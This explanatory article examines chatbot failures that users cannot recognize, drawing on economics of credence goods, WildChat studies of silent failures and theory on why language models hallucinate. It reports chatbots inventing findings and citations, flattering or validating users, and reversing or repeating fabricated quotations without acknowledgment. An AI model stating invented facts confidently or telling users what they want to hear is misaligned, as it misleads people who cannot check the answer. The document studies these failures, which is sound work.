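# Chatbot failures that users cannot recognize

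## What it means for a user to be unable to recognize a failure

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic all run on large language models, which their developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word in a passage. Further training on human feedback shapes the tone and quality of the answers. Many chatbots can now also search the web or open a document before answering. People use them to plan trips, summarise papers, understand a diagnosis or talk over a quarrel.

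Most chatbot conversations are private. The company that runs the chatbot may keep a record, but no editor or colleague reads the answers alongside the user. Outsiders therefore learn of a bad answer mostly when the user posts a screenshot, complains, or tells an official, and the user has to notice that something was wrong before doing any of these.

Some bad answers give the user few signs that anything is wrong. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Slant is a consistent tilt in what answers include, omit or favour, which researchers measure over many answers against a stated reference point. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Each is sometimes easy to see. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an academic commentary on hallucination, opens with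 an error that most readers can recognize without help: in February 2025, the summary that Google generates above its search results repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

### The definition, and a case to try it on

A failure is an answer that is false, misleading or against the user's interests by a standard the user would accept if fully informed. A failure is unrecognizable if the user could not identify it with the knowledge, comparisons and time they have when they use the answer. So a failure that one user is unable to recognize can be obvious to another.

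In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026), a researcher who writes a newsletter about careful use of AI, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary gave the wrong year of publication and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper does not contain that figure, and the study did not look at memory. It was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, which people wrote in workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. Illingworth writes that he caught the invented finding only because the paper was his. If someone else had written it, he could not have known from the summary alone that the finding was false.

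A student who needed a statistic by the evening and had no access to the journal could not have recognized that sentence about memory as a failure. One can object that most people have access to some source, and that the student should have looked. Illingworth himself estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and if so, users can check all but a very few invented facts.

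Two minutes is a fair estimate for checking a single figure. At that rate, an answer with thirty factual statements would take an hour to check, and the user does not know which ones most need checking. Still, the objection has some merit, because a failure can go unrecognized without being unrecognizable. A user who had the time, the source and a good reason to check, but did not, has missed a recognizable failure. Some of what people describe as undetectable AI error may well be of this kind.

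### What recognition requires

To recognize a failure, a user needs a standard to compare the answer with, a reason to make the comparison, and judgement that is unaffected by the answer.

To recognize a failure, a user has to compare the chatbot's answer with something they already know or can find. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus examines five common ways of deciding whether to believe a claim found online and argues that chatbots hinder all of them to some degree.

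- **Authority.** Readers give credit to established sources. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people talk and no independent model of the world they talk about.
- **Style.** A person who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, since people tend to pick up the two together. A language model can produce the manner without the knowledge.
- **Plausibility.** This works in one direction only. It lets a reader throw out the ridiculous, but it cannot confirm what remains.
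- **Calibration.** A reader tests the source on what they already know and trusts it on the rest. Magnus got a decent account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science from ChatGPT, and then a badly wrong account of an obscure thesis closely related to it.
- **Sampling.** A reader consults several sources and believes what they agree on. Asking several chatbots adds little, and if the reader is going to consult ordinary sources anyway, Magnus wonders what the chatbot is for.

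Magnus's argument about authority is the most open to dispute. He discusses a model that other researchers trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which did develop an internal representation of the board, but he treats it as a special case. The user's difficulty remains either way, because even a chatbot with a good overall record may be wrong on the point in question. His argument about sampling is more dated, because he ran his examples on a 2023 version of ChatGPT. A chatbot that searches the web and links to what it finds gives the user a standard for judging the answer, at least if the user opens the link.

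Users who have a standard for judging an answer are unlikely to apply it without a reason to. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people handle wrong answers from AI systems and note that users are typically trying to finish a task rather than judge whether a claim is true. They cite earlier work on conversation which found that people seldom assess truthfulness unless something triggers it. High stakes can be a trigger. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reported checking answers more rigorously for academic work or their jobs, and little or not at all in everyday use. When they could not consult an outside source, several relied on intuition about what sounded right. These are self-reports, so participants may have overstated how carefully they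 check. The reports also suggest that high stakes will not prompt users to check an answer if they haven't noticed those stakes.

The requirement of an unaltered judgement is easier to overlook. Users make the comparison with their own judgement, which the answer may already have influenced. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 participants in which adding an explanation to an answer increased people's reliance on it, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. An explanation looks like grounds for the answer, although the same model produced both. The result doesn't show whether the explanation changed what participants thought or only removed their reason to check.

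Users miss each of the main kinds of failure for a different reason. When a chatbot invents a plausible fact, they have no standard to judge it by. Someone who asks about a paper they have not read, or about the tenancy law of a country they have just moved to, is asking because they lack the knowledge that would expose a mistake.

A user who sees only one answer cannot make the comparison needed to recognize slant. Suppose a user asks for the arguments for and against rent control, and the chatbot gives four good arguments on one side and two feeble ones on the other. All six may be accurate. The imbalance could be due to chance or to how the user worded the question, or it could fairly reflect the evidence. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to ask the question many times, or ask matching questions with the sides reversed. Slant fits the requirements less neatly than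 invented facts do, because this user may know the subject well and have a good standard for judging answers, but be unable to apply it to a single one.

When a chatbot validates a user, the user lacks a reason to question the answer. Suppose a man describes a falling-out with his sister and asks whether he was right to stop speaking to her. If the answer is warm and takes his side, nothing in it prompts him to look again. It may also make him more confident in his own judgement, which he will then use to assess the advice. How often chatbots have this effect, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

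### What the definition leaves out

An unreported failure is one that the user noticed but told nobody about. Someone who spots a wrong date and closes the window leaves no more trace in the transcript than someone who believed the date. Researchers who work from recorded conversations often cannot tell the two apart, so they need a broader category, the invisible failure, which is any failure to which the user shows no overt reaction in the transcript. The difference between unreported and unrecognized failures matters for remedies, because an easier complaint form would bring in more reports of failures that users notice but would not help with unnoticed ones. At the other extreme, a legible failure is one that a stranger without special knowledge can recognize from a single screenshot.

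A company concealing a failure is different from a user being unable to recognize it. A developer may know from its own tests that a model gets some class of question wrong and keep quiet about it, but an alert user might still catch each wrong answer. More often, probably, nobody at the company knows about the particular answer either. A failure can also be both concealed and unrecognizable to users. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines providers that bill for language models by the token, a fragment of text, where customers have difficulty verifying the quantity. The paper identifies a systematic vulnerability and a significant incentive to exploit it. A provider that padded its bills would be concealing an overcharge that its customers were in no position to recognize.

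A failure can be unrecognizable without being harmful. The summary of Illingworth's paper gave the year as 2019 instead of 2018. Few readers could have spotted the mistake, but it would have caused only a small error in somebody's bibliography. The invented finding in the same summary could have done more harm by ending up in a lecture or a grant application.

The phrase "by a standard the user would accept if fully informed" keeps mere disagreement from counting as a failure. A user who dislikes a correct answer has not found an error in it. Neither has a critic who thinks the user should have wanted different advice, unless the user would agree after learning the facts. The phrase's obvious weakness is that nobody can consult the fully informed version of a user. This hardly matters for invented facts, since almost no one wants a made-up statistic. But on politics or family quarrels, two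 well-informed people may still hold different standards. A measurement of slant therefore has to state its reference point, so that readers who reject the reference point can also reject the finding.

### Which answers are credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem with goods and services. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, and experience qualities, which the buyer can determine only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. A buyer who dislikes the tuna can stop buying that brand, and Nelson regards the choice of whether to buy again as the main control consumers have over such goods. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added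 credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use.

Even after using something, a person may be unable to tell whether it was what they needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that has broken down. The owner does not know which repair it needs, and afterwards can observe only whether the problem is still there. If the car runs, the owner cannot tell whether the mechanic made the right repair or replaced a whole engine that needed only an adjustment. A customer with enough expertise does not have this problem. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person's probability of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families surely differ from others in more than medical knowledge,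 but the pattern is what one would expect if knowledge lets patients turn down treatment they do not need.

Nelson wrote about qualities rather than whole products, which suits chatbot answers because a single answer can have search, experience and credence qualities. When a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, the user can see on reading it that it is short and comes with instructions, so those are search qualities. Whether the spreadsheet accepts the formula is an experience quality, which the user finds out within seconds. Whether the formula returns the right number may be a credence quality, if the user asked for it because the sum was too hard to do by hand.

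Credence qualities dominate when a good answer and a bad one look the same afterwards. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classical examples of credence goods. A sore throat that clears up in a week would have cleared up whether the advice was good or bad. A contract clause drafted with a chatbot's help can go ten years without a dispute to test it. Summaries of documents that the user will never open are credence goods almost by design, and so is much personal advice, since the user can't see how the other choice would have turned out. Opening hours, recipes and train times are not credence goods, even when a chatbot gets them badly wrong, because the user can discover the error by relying on them.

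The comparison with the mechanic fails in one respect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's mechanic knows what the car needs and can profit by pretending otherwise, and their article is about when he will be tempted to. They explicitly exclude experts who differ in ability or whose effort nobody can observe. A chatbot that produces a false statistic is closer to an incompetent mechanic than to a dishonest one, so their results about prices and fraud do not transfer. But the chatbot's user is still in the customer's position and can, to some extent, use the customer's defences. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. Illingworth similarly asks for the original source of every number he intends to repeat. These requests help only someone who is able to inspect the part or the source.

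Whether an answer is a credence good therefore depends partly on how difficult or expensive it is to check. In *Trust, but Verify*, the economist David Kim (2025) models a buyer who can pay to verify an expert's recommendation. When verification is prohibitively expensive, the buyer gains nothing from the market because buyers wastefully reject recommendations. When it is free, the buyer also gains nothing, because the expert's prices absorb the whole benefit. Both sides do better when the price of verification is somewhere in between. The result for free verification depends on an expert who sets prices with the buyer's options in view, and a monthly chatbot subscription is hardly priced that way. The result for expensive verification is more relevant, and suggests that a user who cannot tell good answers from bad may lose by rejecting good ones as well as by accepting bad ones.

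### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Recognizing a failure is different from acting on that recognition. Blanchard and colleagues criticize existing studies for often conflating the two, and they propose three separate constructs. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the response against at least one other source, which a user can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the user's decision.

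A user can question an answer and try to verify it, yet still not recognize that it is wrong. In a well-known 2023 case, a judge fined two American lawyers who had cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Magnus recounts that one of them had put the question of the cases' authenticity to ChatGPT itself, which assured him that legal databases contained them. His question suggests that he had doubts, but his check failed because he used the chatbot to verify its own answer, and he went on to rely on the citations. A user can also avoid an error without recognizing it, as when someone who distrusts all AI ignores a wrong answer.

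Blanchard and colleagues describe two kinds of skepticism. Output-based skepticism starts from something in the response, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what the user already knows. Category-based skepticism starts from knowing that certain kinds of content, such as citations or medical guidance, are more error-prone or carry higher stakes. When a failure looks exactly like a good answer, nothing in the output can prompt skepticism, so the user has to rely on the category-based kind, for example by checking every citation however respectable it looks. Less is known about this kind, because none of the studies in the review varied the type of content, so none could show whether people look harder at riskier types.

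The same gap limits what anyone can claim about recognition in general. The review's table classifies all eighteen of the studies it lists as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. A participant who goes along with a wrong answer may have believed it, and so failed to recognize the error, or may have had doubts and not cared enough to look into them. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they record only the final decision.

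### When a failure comes to light

Failures can be put in order by the point at which the user could first recognize them.

| When | What exposes the failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Something the user already knows | Microscopic bees that power computers |
| After a check | A source the user can consult in the time available | An invented percentage in a summary of a published paper |
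| After consequences | The result of acting on the answer | A train that does not run on Sundays |
| Only across many answers | Repeated or paired questions, compared side by side | A tilt in how answers describe two political parties |
| Never | Nothing the user is likely to meet | Flattering advice about a choice nobody can rerun |

"Never" means never for that user. A specialist who read the flattering advice might object to it immediately. Failures that show only across many answers usually come out in an audit, a planned test in which someone other than the ordinary user asks many questions and judges the answers against a standard. When a failure can be recognized depends as much on the reader as on the text. Illingworth could recognize the failure in the 27% figure at once, and anyone who opened the paper could recognize it after a check. A reader who repeated the figure and thought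 no more about it would never recognize the failure.

Whether a user could have recognized a failure does not determine who is to blame for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the customer could have recognized the failure by checking correct information elsewhere on the same site.

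Consequences are the least tidy of these ways to find out about a failure, as an accident on Mount Shasta in northern California shows. In late August 2026, three novice hikers relied heavily on Gemini to plan their route and packing for a summit climb. According to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* (2026), they left base camp at 3 a.m. for a planned eight-hour ascent and reached the top at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They lost the route in the dark, one of them fell and injured his knee, and they spent the night in a steep canyon. Rescuers found them the next morning, "exhausted, hungry and thirsty". The county sheriff's office called the reliance on Gemini a critical misstep because its advice had led them to bring far less food and water than they needed.

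The lead climbing ranger, Nick Meyers, was milder. "It wasn't terrible information," he told Jefferson Public Radio for *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), adding that the men also had poor mountain sense and made some bad decisions. The Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, also thought it unclear how much of the incident was due to the hikers. The outcome doesn't show whether the advice was bad. The men had too little food for two days on the mountain, but they had packed for one day, and the list may have been adequate for that. Neither CBS News nor Jefferson Public Radio reproduces the conversation with Gemini, so a reader cannot tell what the men asked, or whether the answer included a warning that they ignored.

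Luck could as easily have hidden a failure here. If the three hikers had climbed faster with the same packing list, they would have been down by evening, a bit thirsty, with no complaint about Gemini. The failure, if it was one, was also probably recognizable under the definition above, because the hikers could have checked the packing advice by calling the local ranger station, but did not. The sheriff's office advises hikers to call before a trip, and the stakes are high enough on a first climb up a high mountain to give them a reason to do so.

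In one of two other incidents that Meyers mentioned from the same year, a visitor had printed a map produced by an AI system. The ranger thought it was "terrible, like really bad", but the visitor had presumably thought it good enough to print. Magnus quotes the AI researchers Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who describe errors of this type as "obvious to an expert but easy to miss for anyone else".

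In Magnus's own trials with ChatGPT, a novice could have recognized some of the wrong answers but not others. He asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. One reply said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows nothing of philosophy can see that this is wrong, because two of the three names do not match. Other replies credited the idea to people named James, Rudner and Douglas. A novice could not tell that these replies were also wrong, but Magnus, who had written the papers, could.

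Expertise helps people judge a chatbot's answers in their own subject, but not in others. A ranger who can spot a bad map at a glance is no better than other users at spotting a wrong answer about his pension. Expertise is also much less useful for predicting where a chatbot is likely to go wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even experts may struggle to identify the tasks on which AI systems perform poorly.

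## How often failures pass without comment in recorded conversations

Most chatbot conversations are private, so counting the failures that users let pass requires people who will share their conversations. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, found them by offering free access to ChatGPT. From April 2023, a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share machine-learning models and data, let anyone use the chatbot without logging in. In return, users agreed at the start of each chat that the institute could publish it. The resulting collection, WildChat, held about a million conversations by the spring of 2024, and a later edition includes conversations up to the summer of 2025.

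Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found a failure in 62,557 of them. The failure was invisible, meaning the user showed no overt reaction, in 79% of the failed conversations and visible in 12%. The remaining 9% were mixed, with the user objecting to one failure but not another. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about half of all the conversations contained a failure and no overt reaction to it from the user.

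Christopher Potts, who is also at Stanford University, and Moritz Sudhof work for Bigspin AI. According to TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?*, a write-up of a podcast episode with Potts, the company analyses real conversations to find failures of this kind. Bigspin has a business interest in a high count, which is a reason to look closely at how Potts and Sudhof arrived at theirs.

### How models judged the conversations

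Language models judged the conversations in two stages. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) separately read each transcript and tagged it with signals, such as a factual error, an answer that missed the user's intent, or a correction from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the signals to decide whether the conversation contained a failure, what type it was, and whether the user had reacted.

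Potts and Sudhof compared judges under different conditions to find out how much such verdicts depend on the judge. They report both the rate of agreement and kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. If judges agree in a proportion p of cases, and would agree in a proportion c by chance alone, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

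| Verdict | Judges saw only the signals | Judges saw only the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 93% (kappa 0.85) | 78% (0.42) |
| Invisible failure | 91% (0.83) | 75% (0.46) |
| Visible failure | 96% (0.67) | 95% (0.54) |

Agreement is high in the left-hand column partly because the judges worked from the same list of signals and did not have to identify the signals themselves. When they read the conversation itself, they disagreed more than a fifth of the time about whether anything had gone wrong. They agreed more on whether the user had corrected the chatbot (kappa 0.70) than on whether the chatbot had made a factual error (kappa 0.49). Judges can see a correction in the text, but they have to know the subject to spot an error such as a false date.

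The failure rate was much lower in an earlier version of the paper, for which Potts and Sudhof used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a different sample from WildChat and set it to leave out doubtful signals. By that count, the chatbot failed to meet the user's goal in 29,640 of 168,563 conversations, or 18%, compared with 63% in the later version. The share of failures that drew no visible reaction was nearly the same, at 78% in the earlier version and 79% in the later one if mixed cases count as reactions. The finding that most failures draw no comment therefore holds despite a large change in what counts as a failure. The share of all conversations that go silently wrong is much less stable, at 14% in the earlier version and half in the later one.

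For the earlier version, the two researchers also each read 100 transcripts with the model's analysis in front of them, so this was not a blind test. They report that the model consistently caught problems they were prone to overlook, which suggests that some failures are hard to see even for a reader who is looking for them.

### The confidence trap, the silent mismatch and the walkaway

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several.

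In a **confidence trap**, the chatbot states something false without hedging and the user does not challenge it. One user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019. The chatbot named Baltimore, citing the FBI, and when asked for a number gave 348 homicides. The user then asked about Chicago, and the chatbot gave 492. Asked again which city had the most homicides, it said Chicago, without mentioning its earlier answer. The researchers' model labeled this both a confidence trap and a "contradiction unravel", in which a chatbot reverses itself without acknowledging it. The user may have asked about Chicago out of curiosity, or because Baltimore sounded wrong. If Baltimore sounded wrong, the user recognized the failure and corrected it in three short questions without complaining.

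A **silent mismatch** is a competent answer to a question the user did not ask. Suppose a tenant asks how to stop a lease from renewing automatically, and the chatbot explains how to end a lease early. The explanation may be accurate, but if the tenant does not see that these are different procedures, neither the tenant nor the chatbot will point out the mismatch.

In a **walkaway**, the conversation stops with the user's goal unmet and no sign of displeasure. For example, someone asks for a spreadsheet formula to sort a list by date, gets one that sorts the dates alphabetically, and never writes again. In the definition they gave their judges, Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that this type is the hardest to identify, because judges have only the absence of a signal to go on. Judges who read the bare transcripts agreed on it just 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16.

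The other types include conversations that drift away from the request, conversations that go round in circles, partial recoveries, and a "mystery failure" type for cases that fit nowhere else. The boundaries between types are not very stable. Drift was the most common type in the earlier version of the paper, but in the later version judges had a kappa of only 0.32 for it, even when they worked from the signals.

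### Whether the user would call it a failure

A model that judges a transcript applies its own standard, which the user may not share. In one conversation that Potts and Sudhof describe, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for the leader of a staff learning group's first meeting. The chatbot wrote something generic (welcome everyone, do an icebreaker, agree on ground rules) and exceeded the word limit. The researchers treat this as a failure of interaction, because the chatbot should have asked about the grade level and subject.

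The teacher might agree. Or the teacher might have cut two sentences, printed the page and thought no more about it, in which case the answer was not a failure under the definition used here. This uncertainty affects many cases. When Claude Opus examined 1,038 failed conversations more closely for the earlier version, it found that in 79% the chatbot had given an answer where it could have asked for clarification. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their ratings do not measure what users thought, and that a merely acceptable conversation may have met the user's needs.

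A second case from the same analysis is much more clearly a failure. A user asked whether a newly hired employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. The chatbot replied that the employee generally would, and described Sweden's 480-day system at length. According to the model judge, it left out a minimum period of employment required before the leave. Any user would want to know about such a condition, but one who had to ask the question would have been unlikely to notice that it was missing.

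### Whether newer models fail less

The conversations come from old models. GPT-3.5 produced 76% of the first million WildChat conversations and GPT-4 produced the rest, according to *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis on how WildChat users respond to errors. Both models are far behind what people use in 2026.

Potts and Sudhof first had Claude Opus predict whether the faults it found would persist in a substantially more capable model. In 94% of cases, it predicted that they probably or definitely would. They later tested this more directly by giving newer models 2,000 prompts from single-turn conversations, in which the user writes once and the chatbot answers once. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases, and the newer models' answers failed in less than 10%.

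This large improvement does not fit the prediction well, though it may be somewhat overstated. In the earlier version, Potts and Sudhof argue that their judge could be trusted to catch GPT-4's mistakes because it was much more capable than GPT-4. A judge lacks this advantage when it grades models about as capable as itself, and it could miss errors that it would also make.

Most of the failures that remained were again invisible, but this finding carries little weight because no user was there to react to the new answers. Researchers generated them in 2026 from prompts that people had typed years earlier. The test is good evidence that failures have become rarer, at least on short requests, but it doesn't measure how often today's users notice the remaining ones.

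### Why programmers object most

Potts and Sudhof compared the ten most common subject areas and found that only software development was strongly associated with visible failures. Their explanation is that code is easy to verify and that many of the people who ask for it are experts who are inclined to object.

Whether a program runs is an experience quality, like whether a spreadsheet accepts a formula. Coding failures probably also draw comment for a practical reason. A programmer whose code has crashed still needs working code, and the easiest way to get it is to paste the error message into the chat, which leaves a reaction in the transcript. Someone given the wrong date for a battle has no similar need to return to the chat.

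Failures can go unnoticed even in subjects where answers are easy to check. The researchers' model rated some programs acceptable even though they used outdated syntax. Such code runs today but breaks after some later update, long after the conversation has ended. The size of the contrast between subjects also depends on the statistic. Potts and Sudhof used one that compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance, and they warn that it can exaggerate small differences. The contrast also appears in plain percentages, but it is weaker.

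If experts in a subject object more, people who are skilled at using chatbots might as well.

### Skilled users and their higher failure rate

For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled 1,000 English conversations for each month from May 2023 to July 2025 from the larger edition of WildChat. They excluded two unusual clusters, one of which contained thousands of near-identical requests based on a viral template for image prompts. This left 20,969 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each user's fluency with the chatbot on four levels, from minimal to high. It graded users higher for asking for revisions and questioning the output, and lower for passively accepting it.

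The most fluent users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But the most fluent users visibly reacted to them far more often. The table below converts the paper's percentages into counts per 100 conversations and labels failures that were neither visible nor invisible as mixed.

| Per 100 conversations | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
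| With a failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible only | 38 | 3 |
| Mixed | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| Invisible only | 14 | 21 |

Fluent users have a higher failure rate partly because they attempt harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. Their conversations are also longer, and a conversation counts as failed if anything in it goes wrong, so each additional answer adds another chance of failure.

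Potts and Sudhof tried to separate these influences with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. Each extra point of complexity lowered the odds that a conversation had no failures by about 40%. With complexity and length held constant, each step up in fluency raised those odds by about 12%. The paradox therefore arises mostly because more fluent users attempt more complex tasks, much as a surgeon who takes the most difficult cases can lose more patients than a less skilled colleague.

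Fluency was more strongly related to visibility, and each step up roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible. Each additional point of task complexity cut those odds by more than a third, so failures on harder tasks were more likely to pass without comment.

Some of the link between users' fluency and their noticing of failures comes from how the researchers measured fluency, so it is unclear how much reflects an effect of skill. Sonnet graded users' fluency on the same transcripts in which other models looked for reactions to failures. A user who writes "that's wrong, try again" is graded as more engaged, and the same sentence makes the failure visible in the transcript. A user who sees the mistake, closes the window and looks the answer up elsewhere is graded as passive and counted as having missed it, though leaving may have been the more skilful choice. Testing fluency beforehand,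 on other tasks, would avoid this problem.

The most fluent users let at least one failure pass in about 26 of every 100 conversations, compared with about 21 for the least fluent. These figures combine the table's mixed and invisible rows. The most fluent users' engagement exposed many failures, but their harder tasks produced enough new ones that they did no better on this measure.

The second paper partly repeats the first on later data. The mix of failure types was much the same, but the overall failure rate was 33%, about half the rate in the first paper. Newer models may account for some of the drop, and so may the removal of the image prompts, which seem often to have produced poor results.

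### What a user's silence can mean

The instructions to the judges define an invisible failure as one where the user "did not catch it or react to it". But a user can catch a failure without reacting to it. The instructions also describe the user as leaving with a false sense of success, which fits only a user who did not catch the failure.

In about 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message. A failure in one of these is invisible almost by definition, because a visible reaction would have required a second message. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%. The lower figure is more informative because these users did write again and could have objected. But a user who continues without objecting may have noticed the mistake and not needed that part of the answer.

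Erdal documents a user who noticed a chatbot's error and left without commenting on it. In June 2023, the user asked ChatGPT for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case about a patient's right to stop medical treatment. ChatGPT wrote that the case concerned a woman sterilized without her consent. The user typed the case name again, received the same story, and left. A new conversation from the same internet address began 29 seconds later with the same request. This time ChatGPT produced a story about a teenager and blood transfusions, and the user replied that it was incorrect and explained what the case was about. Someone who read only the first conversation would have had little reason to suspect that the user knew the answer was false.

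In another conversation, a user asked for ancient Greek passages about the laurels given to Olympic athletes. The chatbot quoted some lines from Pausanias, a Greek travel writer, and linked to the page. The user opened the link and reported that the lines were not there, but the chatbot repeated them and added more invented text. The user then asked for the full text of the section, which was on the linked page. The chatbot gave the invented text a third time, and the conversation ended without the user commenting on this last failure, though they were able to recognize it.

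These cases prove that unreported failures exist in WildChat, but not that they are common. Erdal looked for users who disputed errors over several turns. He narrowed nearly a million conversations to about 98,000 and found 24 that were suitable. He had no way to find users who noticed an error and never mentioned it anywhere.

WildChat users are also unusual. They used a free chatbot on a site for machine-learning developers and accepted that strangers might read what they wrote. They may know more about chatbots than most people and catch more errors. But because they paid nothing and had no account to return to, they may also have cared less about the answers and been quicker to leave. These tendencies would have opposite effects on the invisible share, and nobody can tell from the logs which is stronger.

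The 79% shows that a developer who relied on user complaints would miss most of the failures that the model judges found. It is not an estimate of how many failures users were unable to recognize. That share could be nearly as high if most of the silent users believed what they read, or much lower if many of them noticed the failure or were content with an answer that a model marked down.

### Asking the users

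Researchers cannot separate unrecognized failures from unreported ones without asking users. Laboratory experiments on belief in wrong answers partly do this, but the experimenter chooses the question, and participants have little reason to care about the answer. A field study could recruit people who use a chatbot for their own purposes, pick some of their conversations at random, and ask them soon after each one whether anything in the chatbot's answers seemed wrong and how sure they were. Specialists who had not seen the users' responses would then judge the same answers, and each user would say whether they accepted the specialist's objections.

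A failure would be unreported if the user had pointed it out to the researchers but not to the chatbot. It would be unrecognized if the user had missed it but agreed that it was a failure once it was explained. If the user disagreed, it might not be a failure. To learn which failures were unrecognizable in the stricter sense, the researchers could ask a random half of the participants to check the answer with the sources and time they would normally have, and see which failures they still missed.

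Asking users whether something is wrong makes them suspicious, so they would report doubts they did not have at the time. The sample would therefore need many correct answers, to measure how often users raise false alarms, and each user should be asked only once. An easier method is to link conversations from the same address, as Erdal did, and count how often users return within minutes to ask the same thing again. This would catch the person who restarted the chat about the Canadian case, but would miss anyone who gave up on the chatbot and consulted a law book.

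## Invented facts and citations that look correct

Wording does little to help users recognize an invented fact, because a model writes false statements the same way it writes true ones.

### Why false statements resemble true ones

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a huge body of text which passages are likely. Some features of that text follow patterns that recur many times, such as the format of an American case citation, which normally gives the names of the parties, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page and a year. But some details follow no pattern. The page on which a case begins can't be worked out from the parties' names, so the model can get it right only if it has retained that particular fact.

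When a model cites a court case from memory, it produces the names, punctuation and page number in the same way, by estimating what text is likely. If the case appeared often in the training text, the likeliest page number is probably the right one. If the case appeared once or never, the model still produces a perfectly formatted citation with a plausible page number. Correct formatting, detail and an assured tone are therefore very weak evidence that a citation is real.

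In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Few users ask the same question three times, so most would see only one date, which would look like a fact.

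Their mathematical argument begins with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model can serve as a judge if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly must also write errors:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

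The error rate in judging is measured on a test where half the statements are true and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The term δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from actual frequencies, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for a birthday because there are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell the right date from a wrong one will misjudge close to half the statements, so the lower bound on its error rate in writing approaches 100%.

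For facts without a pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The result fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. It also fits a finding, cited in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, that ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus.

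Kalai and colleagues reject the common explanation that models hallucinate because they write one word at a time. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and their proof applies to any model that fits the distribution of text. They also deny that hallucination is inevitable, since a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They cite earlier research which found that a model's internal activations carry some information about whether its answer is accurate, but readers don't see these activations.

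### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

After pretraining, developers train their models further, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this aim. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score even if it has only a 10% chance of being right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

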